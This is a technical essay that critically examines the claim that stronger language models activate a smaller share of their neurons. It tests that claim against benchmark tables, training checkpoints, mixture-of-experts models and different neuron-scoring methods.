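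Something like this happens between Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the share of neurons activated falls from 3.7% to 2.3%, a drop of 38%, but the number activated falls by only about 6%. On the other six benchmarks, the share falls but the number rises, so whether the newer model activates more or fewer neurons depends on which measure is used.

The raw number also depends on model size. The threshold rule takes the top thousandth of each layer, so Qwen2.5-7B gets about 530 places per answer and Qwen1.5-7B about 350. When Cao and colleagues used 15 places in every layer instead, Qwen2.5-7B activated between 6% and 33% fewer neurons than Qwen1.5-7B on all seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B has four fewer layers, and so 12.5% fewer places, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. There may therefore be a real decrease from the older model to the newer one, though smaller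 than the decrease in the shares.

Under the top-thousandth rule, each answer can add at most 0.1% of a model's neurons to the activated share, whatever the model's size. The 1,319 questions in GSM8K could therefore add up to 132% of the network if no neuron were selected more than once. Qwen2.5-7B reaches 2.3%, so about 98.3% of its selections were neurons that had already been selected. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figure is 96.0%. This fairly small difference in repetition is enough to more than double the activated share.

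Recurrence could differ between models for many reasons that have little to do with ability. A few neurons may have very high scores on almost any text in one model but not in another. The number of layers also matters, because the rule takes neurons from every layer. If the top neurons in some layers change from question to question with little effect on the answer, adding more such layers would raise the share.

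The layer measurements of Hu and colleagues don't suggest that the larger Qwen2.5 model uses much more of its depth. On GSM8K, by their main measure, the 7B model changes from building features to reinforcing them at 75% of its depth, and the 14B model at 69%. This doesn't directly explain the neuron shares, since a model can use the same fraction of its layers but more neurons within each. It does make it less likely that the 14B model is simply doing twice as much processing.

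### Specialised models, long answers and shared ancestry

Cao and colleagues left specialised models such as CodeLlama out of the fit. CodeLlama-7B is Llama-2 trained further on code. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the extra training roughly doubled the score, from 16.4 to 34.1, and the share of activated neurons, from 1.0% to 2.0%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has about twice the share of Qwen2.5-7B on every benchmark, including the two coding ones, where it scores higher.

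They explain these cases by distinguishing general ability from a single skill. On their account, extra training on code raises the coding score without improving the model overall, so the share rises. This may be correct, but it makes the law hard to test, because a higher score can be explained as general improvement if the share falls and as specialisation if it rises. Telling the two apart would require a measure of general ability that doesn't use the share, such as performance on a set of tasks chosen in advance.

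The specialised mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, doesn't fit this account very well, because on two benchmarks it scores lower than Qwen2.5-7B and also activates a smaller share of its neurons. On ARC-Challenge, it scores 66.3 and activates 3.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B scores 86.8 and activates 5.4%. On BIG-bench Hard, it scores 29.1 and activates 3.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B scores 66.0 and activates 6.6%.

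The two DeepSeek models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They could write answers eight times as long as the other models could. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five of the six benchmarks they have in common. On four of those five it activates a smaller share of its neurons, and on the fifth the shares are equal. These results fit the law, but the longer answers might also explain the smaller shares, because long answers can lower the share under a pooled threshold even without any gain in efficiency.

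The result for the other DeepSeek model depends on which model it is compared with. Cao and colleagues call it DeepSeek-Qwen2.5-7B, but Hu and colleagues identify its parent as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model. It activates a smaller share of its neurons than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge and BIG-bench Hard, and a similar or larger share on the other benchmarks. Compared with its closest relative, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scores higher on five of the six benchmarks, and it activates a larger share on five and an equal share on the sixth. Its improvement over that model therefore mostly came with more activated neurons.

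The nine models in the main ranking also provide less evidence than nine unrelated models would. Five are Llama models, three are Qwen models and one is a Gemma model. Models from the same line may share weights, training data and design choices, and the newer ones tend to score better. Anything else that changed over the same period, such as the amount of training data or the style of the answers, could lower the share of activated neurons even if that share has no direct link to ability. Ordinary significance tests treat the nine models as independent, so they overstate how certain the relationship is.

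### Ranking models by score and share

Cao and colleagues also combined the two numbers into a single measure:

combined score = P / √MUI

For example, Qwen2.5-7B has a combined score of 84.5/√2.3, or 55.7, on GSM8K. The researchers ranked nine models by this measure on each of six benchmarks and compared the results with a reference ranking. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 89.4%, compared with 86.4% for rankings by benchmark score alone. The agreement also varied less between benchmarks.

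The weakness is that Cao and colleagues set the reference order by hand, guided by the plot of score against share. An order that takes low shares into account will tend to agree with a measure that gives low shares a better score, even if the share is unrelated to ability. They did not use the best-known alternative, a public ranking based on human votes, because they consider it biased towards style and format. They could still have avoided the circularity by fixing an order from other benchmarks before looking at any shares.

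The improvement is also less general than the averages suggest.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Score and share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| MATH | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| HumanEval | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| MBPP | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 91.7% | 96.2% |

The whole gain comes from ARC-Challenge. Across the other five benchmarks, agreement averages 90.3% for rankings by score alone and 89.6% for the combined rankings. Adding the share lowered agreement on both coding benchmarks.

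This ranking includes none of the 13B or 14B models, and the measure gives odd results for them. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B has a combined score of 84.7/√5.3, or 36.8. This is far below Qwen2.5-7B and also below Llama-3-8B, which has a lower accuracy of 79.5% but a combined score of 39.8. Qwen1.5-14B scores 30.4 and Qwen1.5-7B scores 30.5, even though the 14B model is 12 points more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B has a higher combined score than Qwen2.5-14B on all seven benchmarks, while Qwen1.5-14B leads Qwen1.5-7B on four and trails it on three.

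### Mixture-of-experts models

Large models increasingly use a mixture of experts, which makes the total number of neurons even harder to interpret. In each layer, a small component called a router selects the few experts that process a token. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying and colleagues, September 2025) adapted the index to 13 mixture-of-experts models.

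The router gives each chosen expert a weight, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs in proportion to these weights. Ying and colleagues therefore multiply each neuron's contribution by the weight of its expert:

contribution = g × a × (v · u)

Here g is the expert's weight, and the other terms are the same as in an ordinary model. A neuron in an expert that the router didn't choose contributes nothing at that token. But the denominator includes the neurons of every expert, even those the router never chose.

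Adding experts can therefore lower the share of activated neurons without changing how the model works on the benchmark. Suppose a layer has eight experts of 1,000 neurons each, and a benchmark activates 400 neurons, or 5%. If the developers add eight more experts of the same size that the router never selects on these questions, the share falls to 2.5%, although the model does the same calculations.

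Cao and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models perform well because training them for sparsity amounts to minimising the index. That seems doubtful, because routing limits how many neurons are available for each token, while the index counts neurons over a whole benchmark. Developers often train routers to distribute tokens evenly, and a router that does so will eventually use every expert. In Ying and colleagues' tests with varied questions, typically more than 90% of experts contributed at least once.

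Their main finding is that newer versions within a family score higher and activate a smaller share of neurons, which they see as a sign of better generalisation. The clearest example is Qwen3-Next, which activates a smaller share than Qwen3-30B on all seven benchmarks and scores higher on six. However, Qwen3-Next has 513 experts in each layer, while *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* gives 128 for the coding version of Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-Next's experts are smaller, but it has more neurons in total, which could explain some or all of the drop in the share activated.

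DeepSeek's models give a better comparison because the older and newer versions have the same architecture. From the small version of DeepSeek-V2 to its Coder successor, the score rose on all seven benchmarks, but the share of activated neurons fell on three and rose on four. From the large DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V2.5, the share fell on five and rose on two, mostly by less than one percentage point. The finding of lower shares is based on averages over all the benchmarks and is much less consistent on individual ones.

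The law also doesn't hold across the 13 models as a group. On GSM8K, the correlation between the share and the logarithm of the score is 0.43, so the better models tend to activate a larger share. DeepSeek-MoE, one of the weakest, activates 1.6% and scores 59.6, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B activates the same share and scores 87.9.

Ying and colleagues emphasise the low shares of the two GPT-OSS models and suggest that strong generalisation may explain why people find GPT-5 so useful in practice. GPT-5 is a different model, whose neurons outsiders can't examine. The two open models also differ considerably from each other:

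| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B, score and share | GPT-OSS-120B, score and share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 and 1.6% | 85.7 and 4.4% |
| MATH | 74.2 and 2.5% | 75.9 and 6.6% |
| HumanEval | 84.7 and 0.8% | 81.1 and 1.7% |
| MMLU | 80.1 and 6.8% | 84.5 and 17.2% |

The 120B model activates a share of its neurons more than twice as large as the 20B model's, with fairly similar scores. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B is much the same. Having more neurons in total can't explain the higher share, because a larger total would lower it. The 120B model has about six times as many parameters, so it probably activates more than ten times as many neurons. If a low share meant better generalisation, the 20B model should generalise better, but it does worse on MMLU, the broadest of these benchmarks.

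Ying and colleagues also counted key experts, defined as those that contribute to at least 60% of a benchmark's questions. On GSM8K, 31.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's experts are key experts, compared with 2.8% of Qwen3-Next's. GPT-OSS-20B activates only 3.1% of the neurons in its key experts, while Qwen3-Next activates 35.4%. They describe GPT-OSS-20B's pattern as collaboration between many experts and associate it with stronger models.

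Architecture is a simpler explanation for at least some of the difference. GPT-OSS-20B's router chooses from 32 experts, so it uses each one far more often than Qwen3-Next's router, which chooses from over 500. Qwen3-Next also has a shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and so can contribute to almost every answer. In all the models with shared experts, the ten experts that contributed most often on MMLU were shared ones. Qwen3-Next scores higher than GPT-OSS-20B on all seven benchmarks despite having a much smaller proportion of key experts, so this proportion doesn't track ability across model families either.

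## Following networks through training

Comparing a network with earlier versions of itself avoids many of the problems of comparing different models. The number of layers, the width of the hidden layer and the vocabulary stay the same, so size can't explain a change in the activated share. However, the network's answers, the training data and the training settings still change as it learns.

Developers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training, but most keep them private. The Allen Institute for AI published thousands of them for its OLMo 2 models. Cao and colleagues calculated the share of activated neurons at eight checkpoints of the 7B version, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each. The table shows the score and the share for three of their seven benchmarks.

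| Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 42.5 and 16.7% | 52.3 and 7.4% | 7.6 and 6.4% |
| 1 trillion | 45.2 and 20.7% | 59.6 and 8.2% | 8.0 and 4.3% |
| 1.5 trillion | 49.1 and 24.1% | 62.2 and 9.4% | 10.8 and 6.3% |
| 2 trillion | 50.7 and 23.9% | 66.0 and 9.4% | 13.5 and 4.8% |
| 2.5 trillion | 51.2 and 24.3% | 66.0 and 9.8% | 15.2 and 6.8% |
| 3 trillion | 53.2 and 25.6% | 71.2 and 9.6% | 15.3 and 6.1% |
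| 3.5 trillion | 53.7 and 23.8% | 71.4 and 9.1% | 16.8 and 5.4% |
| Final | 59.2 and 24.0% | 79.8 and 9.4% | 68.2 and 5.1% |

On MMLU, the score and the share mostly rose together until 3 trillion tokens, with a correlation of 0.97 over the first six checkpoints. The law that Cao and colleagues fitted across models has the opposite sign. The number of activated neurons grew from about 59,000 to 90,000. The share also rose over this period on every other benchmark except GSM8K.

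Cao and colleagues call this direction "accumulating" (a higher score with a larger share) and contrast it with "evolving" (a higher score with a smaller share). In their account, the model accumulates until 3 trillion tokens, as training improves different abilities separately, and then evolves as these gains add up to a general improvement. From 3 trillion tokens to the final checkpoint, the score rose and the share fell on all seven benchmarks.

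The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. For example, under the schedule given in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), this model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, fell from about 98% of its peak at 0.5 trillion tokens to 41% at 3 trillion. Its correlation with the MMLU score is about −0.9. The model may also have written more varied answers as it improved, which would raise the share.

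The share can be unstable during training. On GSM8K, it fell from 6.4% to 4.3% and then returned to 6.3%, while the score rose by only about three points. The share may be steadier in finished models than in this half-trained one, which gets nine in ten questions wrong. Still, these two-point swings are larger than the 1.2-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same benchmark.

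### The jump at the final checkpoint

Between the last two checkpoints, the GSM8K score rose from 16.8 to 68.2. Cao and colleagues list the final checkpoint under the same training stage as the others, but they give it the released model's name. Walsh and colleagues report that the released model went through a further stage, called mid-training, which raised GSM8K from 24.1 to 67.5 and ARC-Challenge from 72.6 to 79.8. Cao and colleagues' scores of 68.2 and 79.8 are so close to the scores after mid-training that their final checkpoint almost certainly includes this stage.

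In this stage, the developers reduced the learning rate to zero and switched the training data to selected web pages, instruction data, synthetic mathematics and the training questions from GSM8K, which are separate from its test questions. They did this three times, with 50 billion tokens in a different order each time, and averaged the three sets of weights.

The new data probably explain most of the gain in arithmetic. When Walsh and colleagues ran the stage on the old pretraining data, the score on their GSM8K test fell from 28.5 to 27.0, whereas a mix with more mathematics raised it to 52.0. LLM-jp (2025), a Japanese project that builds open language models, trained its own 7.7B model on the OLMo 2 mid-training data and raised its GSM8K score from 14.9% to 59.1%.

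The share of activated neurons hardly changed as the model improved. Between 3.5 trillion tokens and the final checkpoint, scores rose on all seven benchmarks, while the share fell on two, rose on three and stayed the same on two. On GSM8K, the model went from solving one problem in six to two in three, while the share fell from 5.4% to 5.1%.

The general fall in the share came earlier, between 3 and 3.5 trillion tokens, when the MMLU score rose by only half a point and the GSM8K score by 1.5. The "evolving" phase therefore includes both this fall and a later, much larger rise in scores. If the share measured the knowledge or effort a model uses, it would probably change most when the scores do.

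### Extra training on code and mathematics

Cao and colleagues also name the two directions in which the score falls.

| | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Accumulating | Evolving |
| Score falls | Coarsening | Collapsing |

They expected a model with extra training in one skill to accumulate on tests of that skill and coarsen on the others. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fits this pattern on all seven benchmarks when compared with Qwen2.5-7B, and CodeLlama-7B mostly fits it when compared with Llama-2-7B. For example, CodeLlama-7B coarsens on GSM8K, a math benchmark, where it scores 23.0 and activates 5.1% of its neurons, while Llama-2-7B scores 25.8 and activates 4.3%.

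Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits less well. Cao and colleagues describe it as accumulating on GSM8K, but they report the same share, 2.3%, for it and the general model. On MMLU, MBPP, ARC-Challenge and BIG-bench Hard, both its score and its share are lower than the general model's. On MBPP, for example, the score falls from 62.1 to 47.9 and the share from 1.6% to 1.5%. A drop in both is collapsing by their definition, yet they say they observed collapsing only when a model had trained on test questions.

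### Training on leaked test questions

To produce that situation deliberately, they trained one copy each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions and answers from two mathematics benchmarks, and another copy of each on those from two coding benchmarks. They hypothesised that this would raise both the score and the share on the leaked tests but lower both on unrelated tests, since the model would memorise answers without becoming more capable in general.

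The results from the leaked tests mostly fit the hypothesis. After training on leaked mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 84.5 to 98.1, and its share of activated neurons rose from 2.4% to 2.8%. Both numbers rose in nine of the twelve results across the six copies. In two others, both on MBPP, the score rose but the share fell. In the remaining one, Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly lower on MATH after training on the MATH answers.

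The unrelated tests fit much less well.

| Model | Leaked tests | ARC score | ARC share | MMLU score | MMLU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Coding | 60.0 to 60.7 | 6.3% to 5.2% | 48.2 to 48.1 | 17.6% to 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 60.0 to 49.5 | 6.3% to 8.2% | 48.2 to 43.9 | 17.6% to 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coding | 81.9 to 81.2 | 5.0% to 6.2% | 64.4 to 66.3 | 18.0% to 18.5% |
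| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 81.9 to 81.6 | 5.0% to 5.9% | 64.4 to 66.1 | 18.0% to 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 86.8 to 88.9 | 5.4% to 5.6% | 71.3 to 56.8 | 17.7% to 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 86.8 to 57.4 | 5.4% to 4.5% | 71.3 to 44.7 | 17.7% to 14.2% |

The score and the share of activated neurons both fell in only four of the twelve results, and in one of those the score fell by just 0.1 points. The other three all come from Qwen2.5-7B. By contrast, Llama-2-7B with leaked mathematics lost about ten points on ARC-Challenge, where Qwen2.5-7B lost about thirty, but its share of activated neurons rose by almost a third. If the four combinations of rises and falls were equally likely, both measures would be expected to fall in three of twelve results, so four is hardly a distinctive sign of contamination.

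The share can also barely change when a model suffers a severe loss of ability. After training on leaked mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 71.3 to 2.2 on HumanEval, while its share went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cao and colleagues label this coarsening, although they reserve "comprehensive breakdown" for collapsing.

The comparison lacks a model trained on the same number of mathematics problems, in the same format, none of which appear in the test. Any narrow training can make a model forget other skills or answer every question in the same style, and either could change the share. Cao and colleagues accept that training on leaked questions and ordinary specialised training look alike on the tests in question. If they can also look alike on unrelated tests, as the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest, the share can't distinguish them.

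### Whether the four labels can be wrong

Two numbers that can each rise or fall give four combinations, so the labels cover every possible result except ties, and no experiment could show that they are wrong. Experiments can test what each label is taken to imply, for instance that an accumulating model needs more training, or that a collapsing one has overfitted to its training data.

Cao and colleagues propose that a growing share on one benchmark may indicate that the model is getting worse at something else. Between 0.5 and 3 trillion tokens, OLMo 2's MMLU share grew by half, but its scores on all six other benchmarks improved. This one case doesn't refute the proposal, because they say only that a growing share may indicate a decline, and the model could have lost some ability that none of the seven benchmarks measures. But a developer who had stopped training because the share was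 rising would have missed the improvements on the other six.

Small changes are also hard to interpret. OLMo 2's HumanEval score and its share of activated neurons both fell between 3 and 3.5 trillion tokens, which counts as collapsing. Cao and colleagues recommend stopping training at once when this happens. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop in score from 9.1 to 8.5 amounts to one problem. A usable rule would need a minimum size for each change, based on how much the score and the share vary between repeated training runs, and researchers would have to fix the rule before looking at the results.

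### Networks trained to compare sparsity

OLMo 2 is a single training run, so it can't show which feature of the model or its training makes the share rise or fall. To find out, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, trained a set of small language models, varying the amount of data, the activation function, and the network's shape and size.

They measured the activation ratio, which is the share of neurons that matter at a single token, averaged over many tokens. At each token, they skipped the neurons that added the least to their layer's output. They adjusted the cutoffs so that skipping caused the same relative error in every layer, and raised that error until the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had increased by 1%. They counted the remaining neurons as active. This threshold is less arbitrary than a fixed top thousandth because it depends on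 how much skipping neurons worsens the model's predictions. However, the ratio is an average over tokens, not a union across them, so its values can't be compared with the activated shares of OLMo 2.

The effect of more training data depended on the activation function. With ReLU, the ratio fell as training went on. With SiLU, a smoother function common in current models, it rose. The fitted curves are

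ReLU: A(D) = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

SiLU: A(D) = −c/D^α + A₀

Here D is the amount of training data in billions of tokens, A₀ is the limit that the ratio approaches with unlimited data, and the other constants are fitted separately for each model. For the models with 1.2 billion parameters, the fitted ratio falls from 9.8% at 10 billion tokens to 9.2% at 100 billion with ReLU, but rises from 32% to 38% with SiLU. Both kinds of model improve with more data, so the correlation between active neurons and performance during training is negative for ReLU and positive for SiLU.

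OLMo 2 uses SwiGLU, a gated block built on the same smooth function as SiLU, and its share of activated neurons rose on most benchmarks for much of training. But the pooled threshold fixes the number of places for each answer, so the rise must come from more variation between answers, not from more active neurons at each token. The resemblance may be a coincidence.

The next table gives the fitted limits and the average scores on common-sense questions for models of different sizes.

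| Parameters | ReLU limit | ReLU score | SiLU limit | SiLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 49.6 | 40.9% | 49.5 |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 52.0 | 39.0% | 52.2 |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 54.7 | 38.5% | 55.8 |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 56.8 | 38.3% | 57.6 |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 60.0 | 38.2% | 59.6 |

At every size, the SiLU model has at least about five times as many active neurons as the ReLU model, but nearly the same score. Across sizes, higher scores go with slightly higher limits for ReLU and slightly lower ones for SiLU. These differences are small and depend on extrapolated curves, and Luo and colleagues conclude that size has little effect on the limit. But small models approach it faster, so a small and a large model trained on the same amount of data could have different ratios for that reason alone.

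A network's shape also affects its activation ratio. Luo and colleagues trained nine ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters and different width-to-depth ratios, where width is the length of the vector that represents each token and depth is the number of layers. Wider, shallower networks had a higher activation ratio up to a width-to-depth ratio of about 114, beyond which the activation ratio stayed around 8%. Very deep, narrow networks had the fewest active neurons but performed worse because they were hard to train.

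The models were too small to score above chance on GSM8K or MMLU, so the study could not test how the ratio relates to harder reasoning. It found that a network's activation function and shape can change how many neurons are active even when the network's ability stays about the same.

### Live units and the difficulty of a task

Researchers have also used counts of active units to measure how complex a task is, reasoning that a network needs more of its units for a harder problem. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, tested this idea in small ReLU networks, most of which learned to play Atari video games. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input. It then receives no training signal, so ordinary training can't revive it. All other units are live, but in practice Norton mainly counted a unit as live if its output was above zero on at least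 1% of the inputs. This is close to a union count over a whole dataset with a threshold of zero.

In an earlier study, Norton had found few live units in networks that played Pong and many more in those that played Space Invaders, and had concluded that the count measured the complexity of the game. The new study withdraws that conclusion. The first layers of these networks had random weights that never changed, so the next layer had to work with whatever they produced. What mattered there was the offset:

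offset = length of the average input / √(sum of the variances of the inputs)

A large offset means that the inputs form a tight group far from zero. Most units are then either on for every input or off for every input, and those that are always off are dead. Pong has a large offset because most of its screen is bright and never changes. Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, keeping the game and the random weights the same, and the number of live units at the end of training rose from 3–6 out of 64 to 59–63.

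The offset also affects counts of sparse autoencoder features. When Norton trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, subtracting the average activation reduced the proportion of dead units from 40.7% to 0.5% at one learning rate.

When Norton trained all the layers on Pong, the number of live units first fell to between 16 and 23 and later recovered to 63 or 64, so the count at a single checkpoint would have depended heavily on when it was taken. In Breakout, another Atari game, a much lower learning rate for one layer kept 36 to 46 units alive instead of 9 to 26, but the scores were lower. The low learning rate may have slowed learning, so this doesn't show that the extra units were useless.

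To test the effect of difficulty more directly, Norton used image classifiers, where the task can change while the pictures stay the same. In one experiment, the network had to sort four classes of pictures into two groups, and some groupings were harder to learn than others. The harder grouping left fewer live units in all 15 pairs of networks with the same pictures and starting weights. The result did not hold in a version with a constant added to the biases of the random layers.

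The number of live units moved the other way in an experiment with a different output layer. This layer always had eight outputs, and the network learned to produce a fixed random pattern for each class. As the number of classes grew from 2 to 32, the median number of live units rose from 10 to 50, while the offset stayed level. The experiments differ in more than the output layer, and Norton doesn't know why the direction changed.

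These networks are small, and a live unit is not the same as an activated neuron in a language model. But the results are a reason not to rank tasks by complexity using a count, since even a perfectly consistent effect in one setup can reverse in another. A researcher who wanted to use a count this way would first need to vary the difficulty in the same kind of network and check whether the count rises or falls. They would also need to repeat the runs, because networks that started from the same random encoder and trained on the same game differed by up to seven live units.

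## How the choice of layer and threshold changes the result

Norton counted live units in a single layer, but most studies of language models count neurons across many layers. Researchers then have to decide how a score in layer 2 compares with a score in layer 30. That decision can change which of two models appears to use more of its neurons.

### Why layers are not interchangeable

Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If h is the stream before a layer and u is what the layer adds, the squared length of the new stream is

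|h + u|² = |h|² + 2(h · u) + |u|²

The last term is never negative, so the stream gets longer unless u points against h. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls this a geometric bias towards growth. Each layer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length, so its input doesn't reflect the stream's actual length. A late layer needs larger weights and outputs to have the same relative effect as an early layer.

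*When Long Helps Short* (2025) finds that the mean and variance of feed-forward activations generally increase with depth in two fine-tuned models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the amount each layer adds relative to the length of the residual stream vector drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. A neuron in a late layer can therefore have a higher raw activation than an early neuron and still change the stream less.

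The number of active neurons also varies with depth, and the pattern differs between models. In *When Long Helps Short*, activity is sparsest in the middle layers. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, found nearly the opposite in a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model they trained with a penalty on activation. The first two layers had the fewest active neurons, and the number peaked in the first half of the network. Within a single layer, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times as many as the average token.

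The penalty affected the number of active neurons much more than depth did. It reduced the average number of neurons above zero at each token from 911 of the 5,632 in a layer to below 30. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% with it, so this roughly thirtyfold reduction made almost no difference to performance.

### Quotas per layer and for the whole network

A top-k-per-layer rule selects the same number of neurons from every layer for each answer, which avoids comparing scores between layers. But the layers still don't contribute equally to the union count, because a layer adds more neurons when its top neurons change from answer to answer. The share of activated neurons can therefore depend mostly on the layers whose top neurons change most, which aren't necessarily the most important layers.

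A different weakness of a network-wide quota is that small differences in scale between layers can strongly affect which neurons it selects. Suppose two layers each have 10,000 neurons with normally distributed scores centered on zero, and the spread is 20% larger in the second layer. A rule that takes the top 20 scores overall will select about 18 neurons from the second layer and 2 from the first. If the spread is twice as large, practically all 20 will come from the second layer.

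The contribution score probably adds to this preference for late layers because it multiplies a neuron's value by how closely its output vector matches the chosen token, and both tend to be higher in late layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* shows how strong the preference can be in Llama-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. A score based on the increase in the correct word's probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, and two other scores selected them only from layers 17 to 31.

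Researchers can also favour certain layers by measuring only those. For example, Yang and colleagues based their final-layer result for chain-of-thought prompts on only the last 20 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers, and Jin and colleagues' result on difficulty comes mainly from the last hidden state.

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was correct. States from the middle layer generally gave slightly better predictions than states from the last, possibly because the last layer is more specialized for predicting the next token than for representing the meaning of the whole answer.

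### Two models that change places

Cao and colleagues use the contribution score for their main results, but their appendix repeats the calculation with raw activation and with a gradient score adapted from Dai and colleagues. The next table gives the share of neurons activated in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order, under each method.

| Benchmark | Contribution, top thousandth per layer | Raw activation, top 10 per layer | Gradient, 0.95 of layer maximum |
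|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% and 2.3% | 1.7% and 2.0% | 0.9% and 1.8% |
| MATH | 5.0% and 3.5% | 2.4% and 3.5% | 2.0% and 4.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.0% and 5.4% | 2.5% and 4.8% | 1.2% and 2.8% |
| HumanEval | 1.5% and 0.9% | 0.8% and 0.9% | 0.3% and 0.4% |
| MBPP | 2.7% and 1.6% | 1.2% and 1.6% | 0.6% and 0.8% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 9.0% and 6.6% | 4.1% and 6.0% | 2.9% and 3.8% |
| MMLU | 18.0% and 17.7% | 9.1% and 19.6% | 6.5% and 14.0% |

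Llama-3.1-8B activates a larger share of its neurons than Qwen2.5-7B on six of the seven benchmarks when activation is measured by contribution score, but a smaller share on all seven when it is measured by either of the other scores.

The change of score probably caused the reversal under raw activation, because the change of threshold can't easily explain it. Ten neurons are 0.070% of a layer in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.053% in Qwen2.5-7B, which has wider layers. A fixed quota should therefore lower Qwen's share relative to Llama's, as it did when Cao and colleagues used a quota of 15 neurons per layer with the contribution score. The cause is harder to identify for the gradient version, because both the score and the type of threshold rule changed. A cutoff at 95% of the layer's maximum is also very strict, so an answer may add only one or two neurons per layer.

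The reversal matters because Cao and colleagues use this pair as an example of how the share can separate models with similar benchmark scores. Their combined measure of accuracy and share gives Qwen2.5-7B 55.7 on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B 46.2. With raw activation, the same formula gives Qwen 59.8 and Llama 66.3, and with the gradient score it gives 63.0 and 91.2. So which model looks more capable depends on how neurons are scored.

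Their other example compares Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B. By contribution score, Llama-2-7B has a smaller share of activated neurons on all seven benchmarks, which they interpret as greater underlying ability. By gradient score, Llama-2-7B has a larger share on four benchmarks, a smaller share on one, and the same share on two.

The Utility Law predicts that better models activate a smaller share of their neurons. It holds up better than these pairwise comparisons, although how strongly it holds depends on the score. The next table shows the correlation between the activated share and the logarithm of accuracy across the five models, for each of the three sets of results.

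| Benchmark | Contribution | Raw activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| MATH | −0.85 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.76 | −0.34 | −0.70 |
| HumanEval | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.93 |
| MBPP | 0.28 | 0.65 | −0.70 |
| BIG-bench Hard | −0.47 | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| MMLU | −0.63 | 0.26 | −0.44 |

The gradient score gives a negative correlation on every benchmark, including the two coding benchmarks where the contribution score gives none. This somewhat supports the law. With raw activation, only GSM8K has a clear negative correlation, and the correlations for coding and MMLU are positive. Five models are too few to measure any of these correlations precisely, and the shares on HumanEval are so small that rounding could change the result considerably.

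### What the 0.921 measures

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5 has a higher share than Llama-3.1 under activation-based methods, and attribute this to different definitions of importance. They argue that the overall trend is still consistent, because the shares from the alternative methods correlate with their original shares (average Spearman correlation of 0.921).

Even a correlation calculated on one benchmark could hide the swap. For n models, the Spearman correlation without ties is

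ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On GSM8K, the contribution score and raw activation put the five models in the same order except for the last two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each of these moves by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A researcher who wanted to compare just those two models would get the opposite answer from two methods that agree almost perfectly by this measure.

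The 0.921 also seems to measure agreement across models and benchmarks together, rather than agreement about models alone. Ranking all 35 combinations of model and benchmark together by their published shares gives 0.957 for raw activation and 0.885 for the gradient score, which average 0.921. MMLU has the highest shares and HumanEval the lowest under every method, mainly because they have different numbers of questions. The pooled rankings can therefore agree closely even if the methods disagree about which models activate more neurons on any given benchmark.

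Calculating the correlation separately for each benchmark removes this effect. The average across the seven benchmarks is then about 0.15 for raw activation and −0.06 for the gradient score. The methods produce quite similar model rankings on GSM8K, but on average their rankings are almost unrelated.

The main text is more cautious than the appendix. It says that the law still largely holds when the method changes, but with more outliers, and it reports a preliminary average Pearson correlation of 0.78. It isn't clear whether this correlation is between different methods or between the share of activated neurons and performance.

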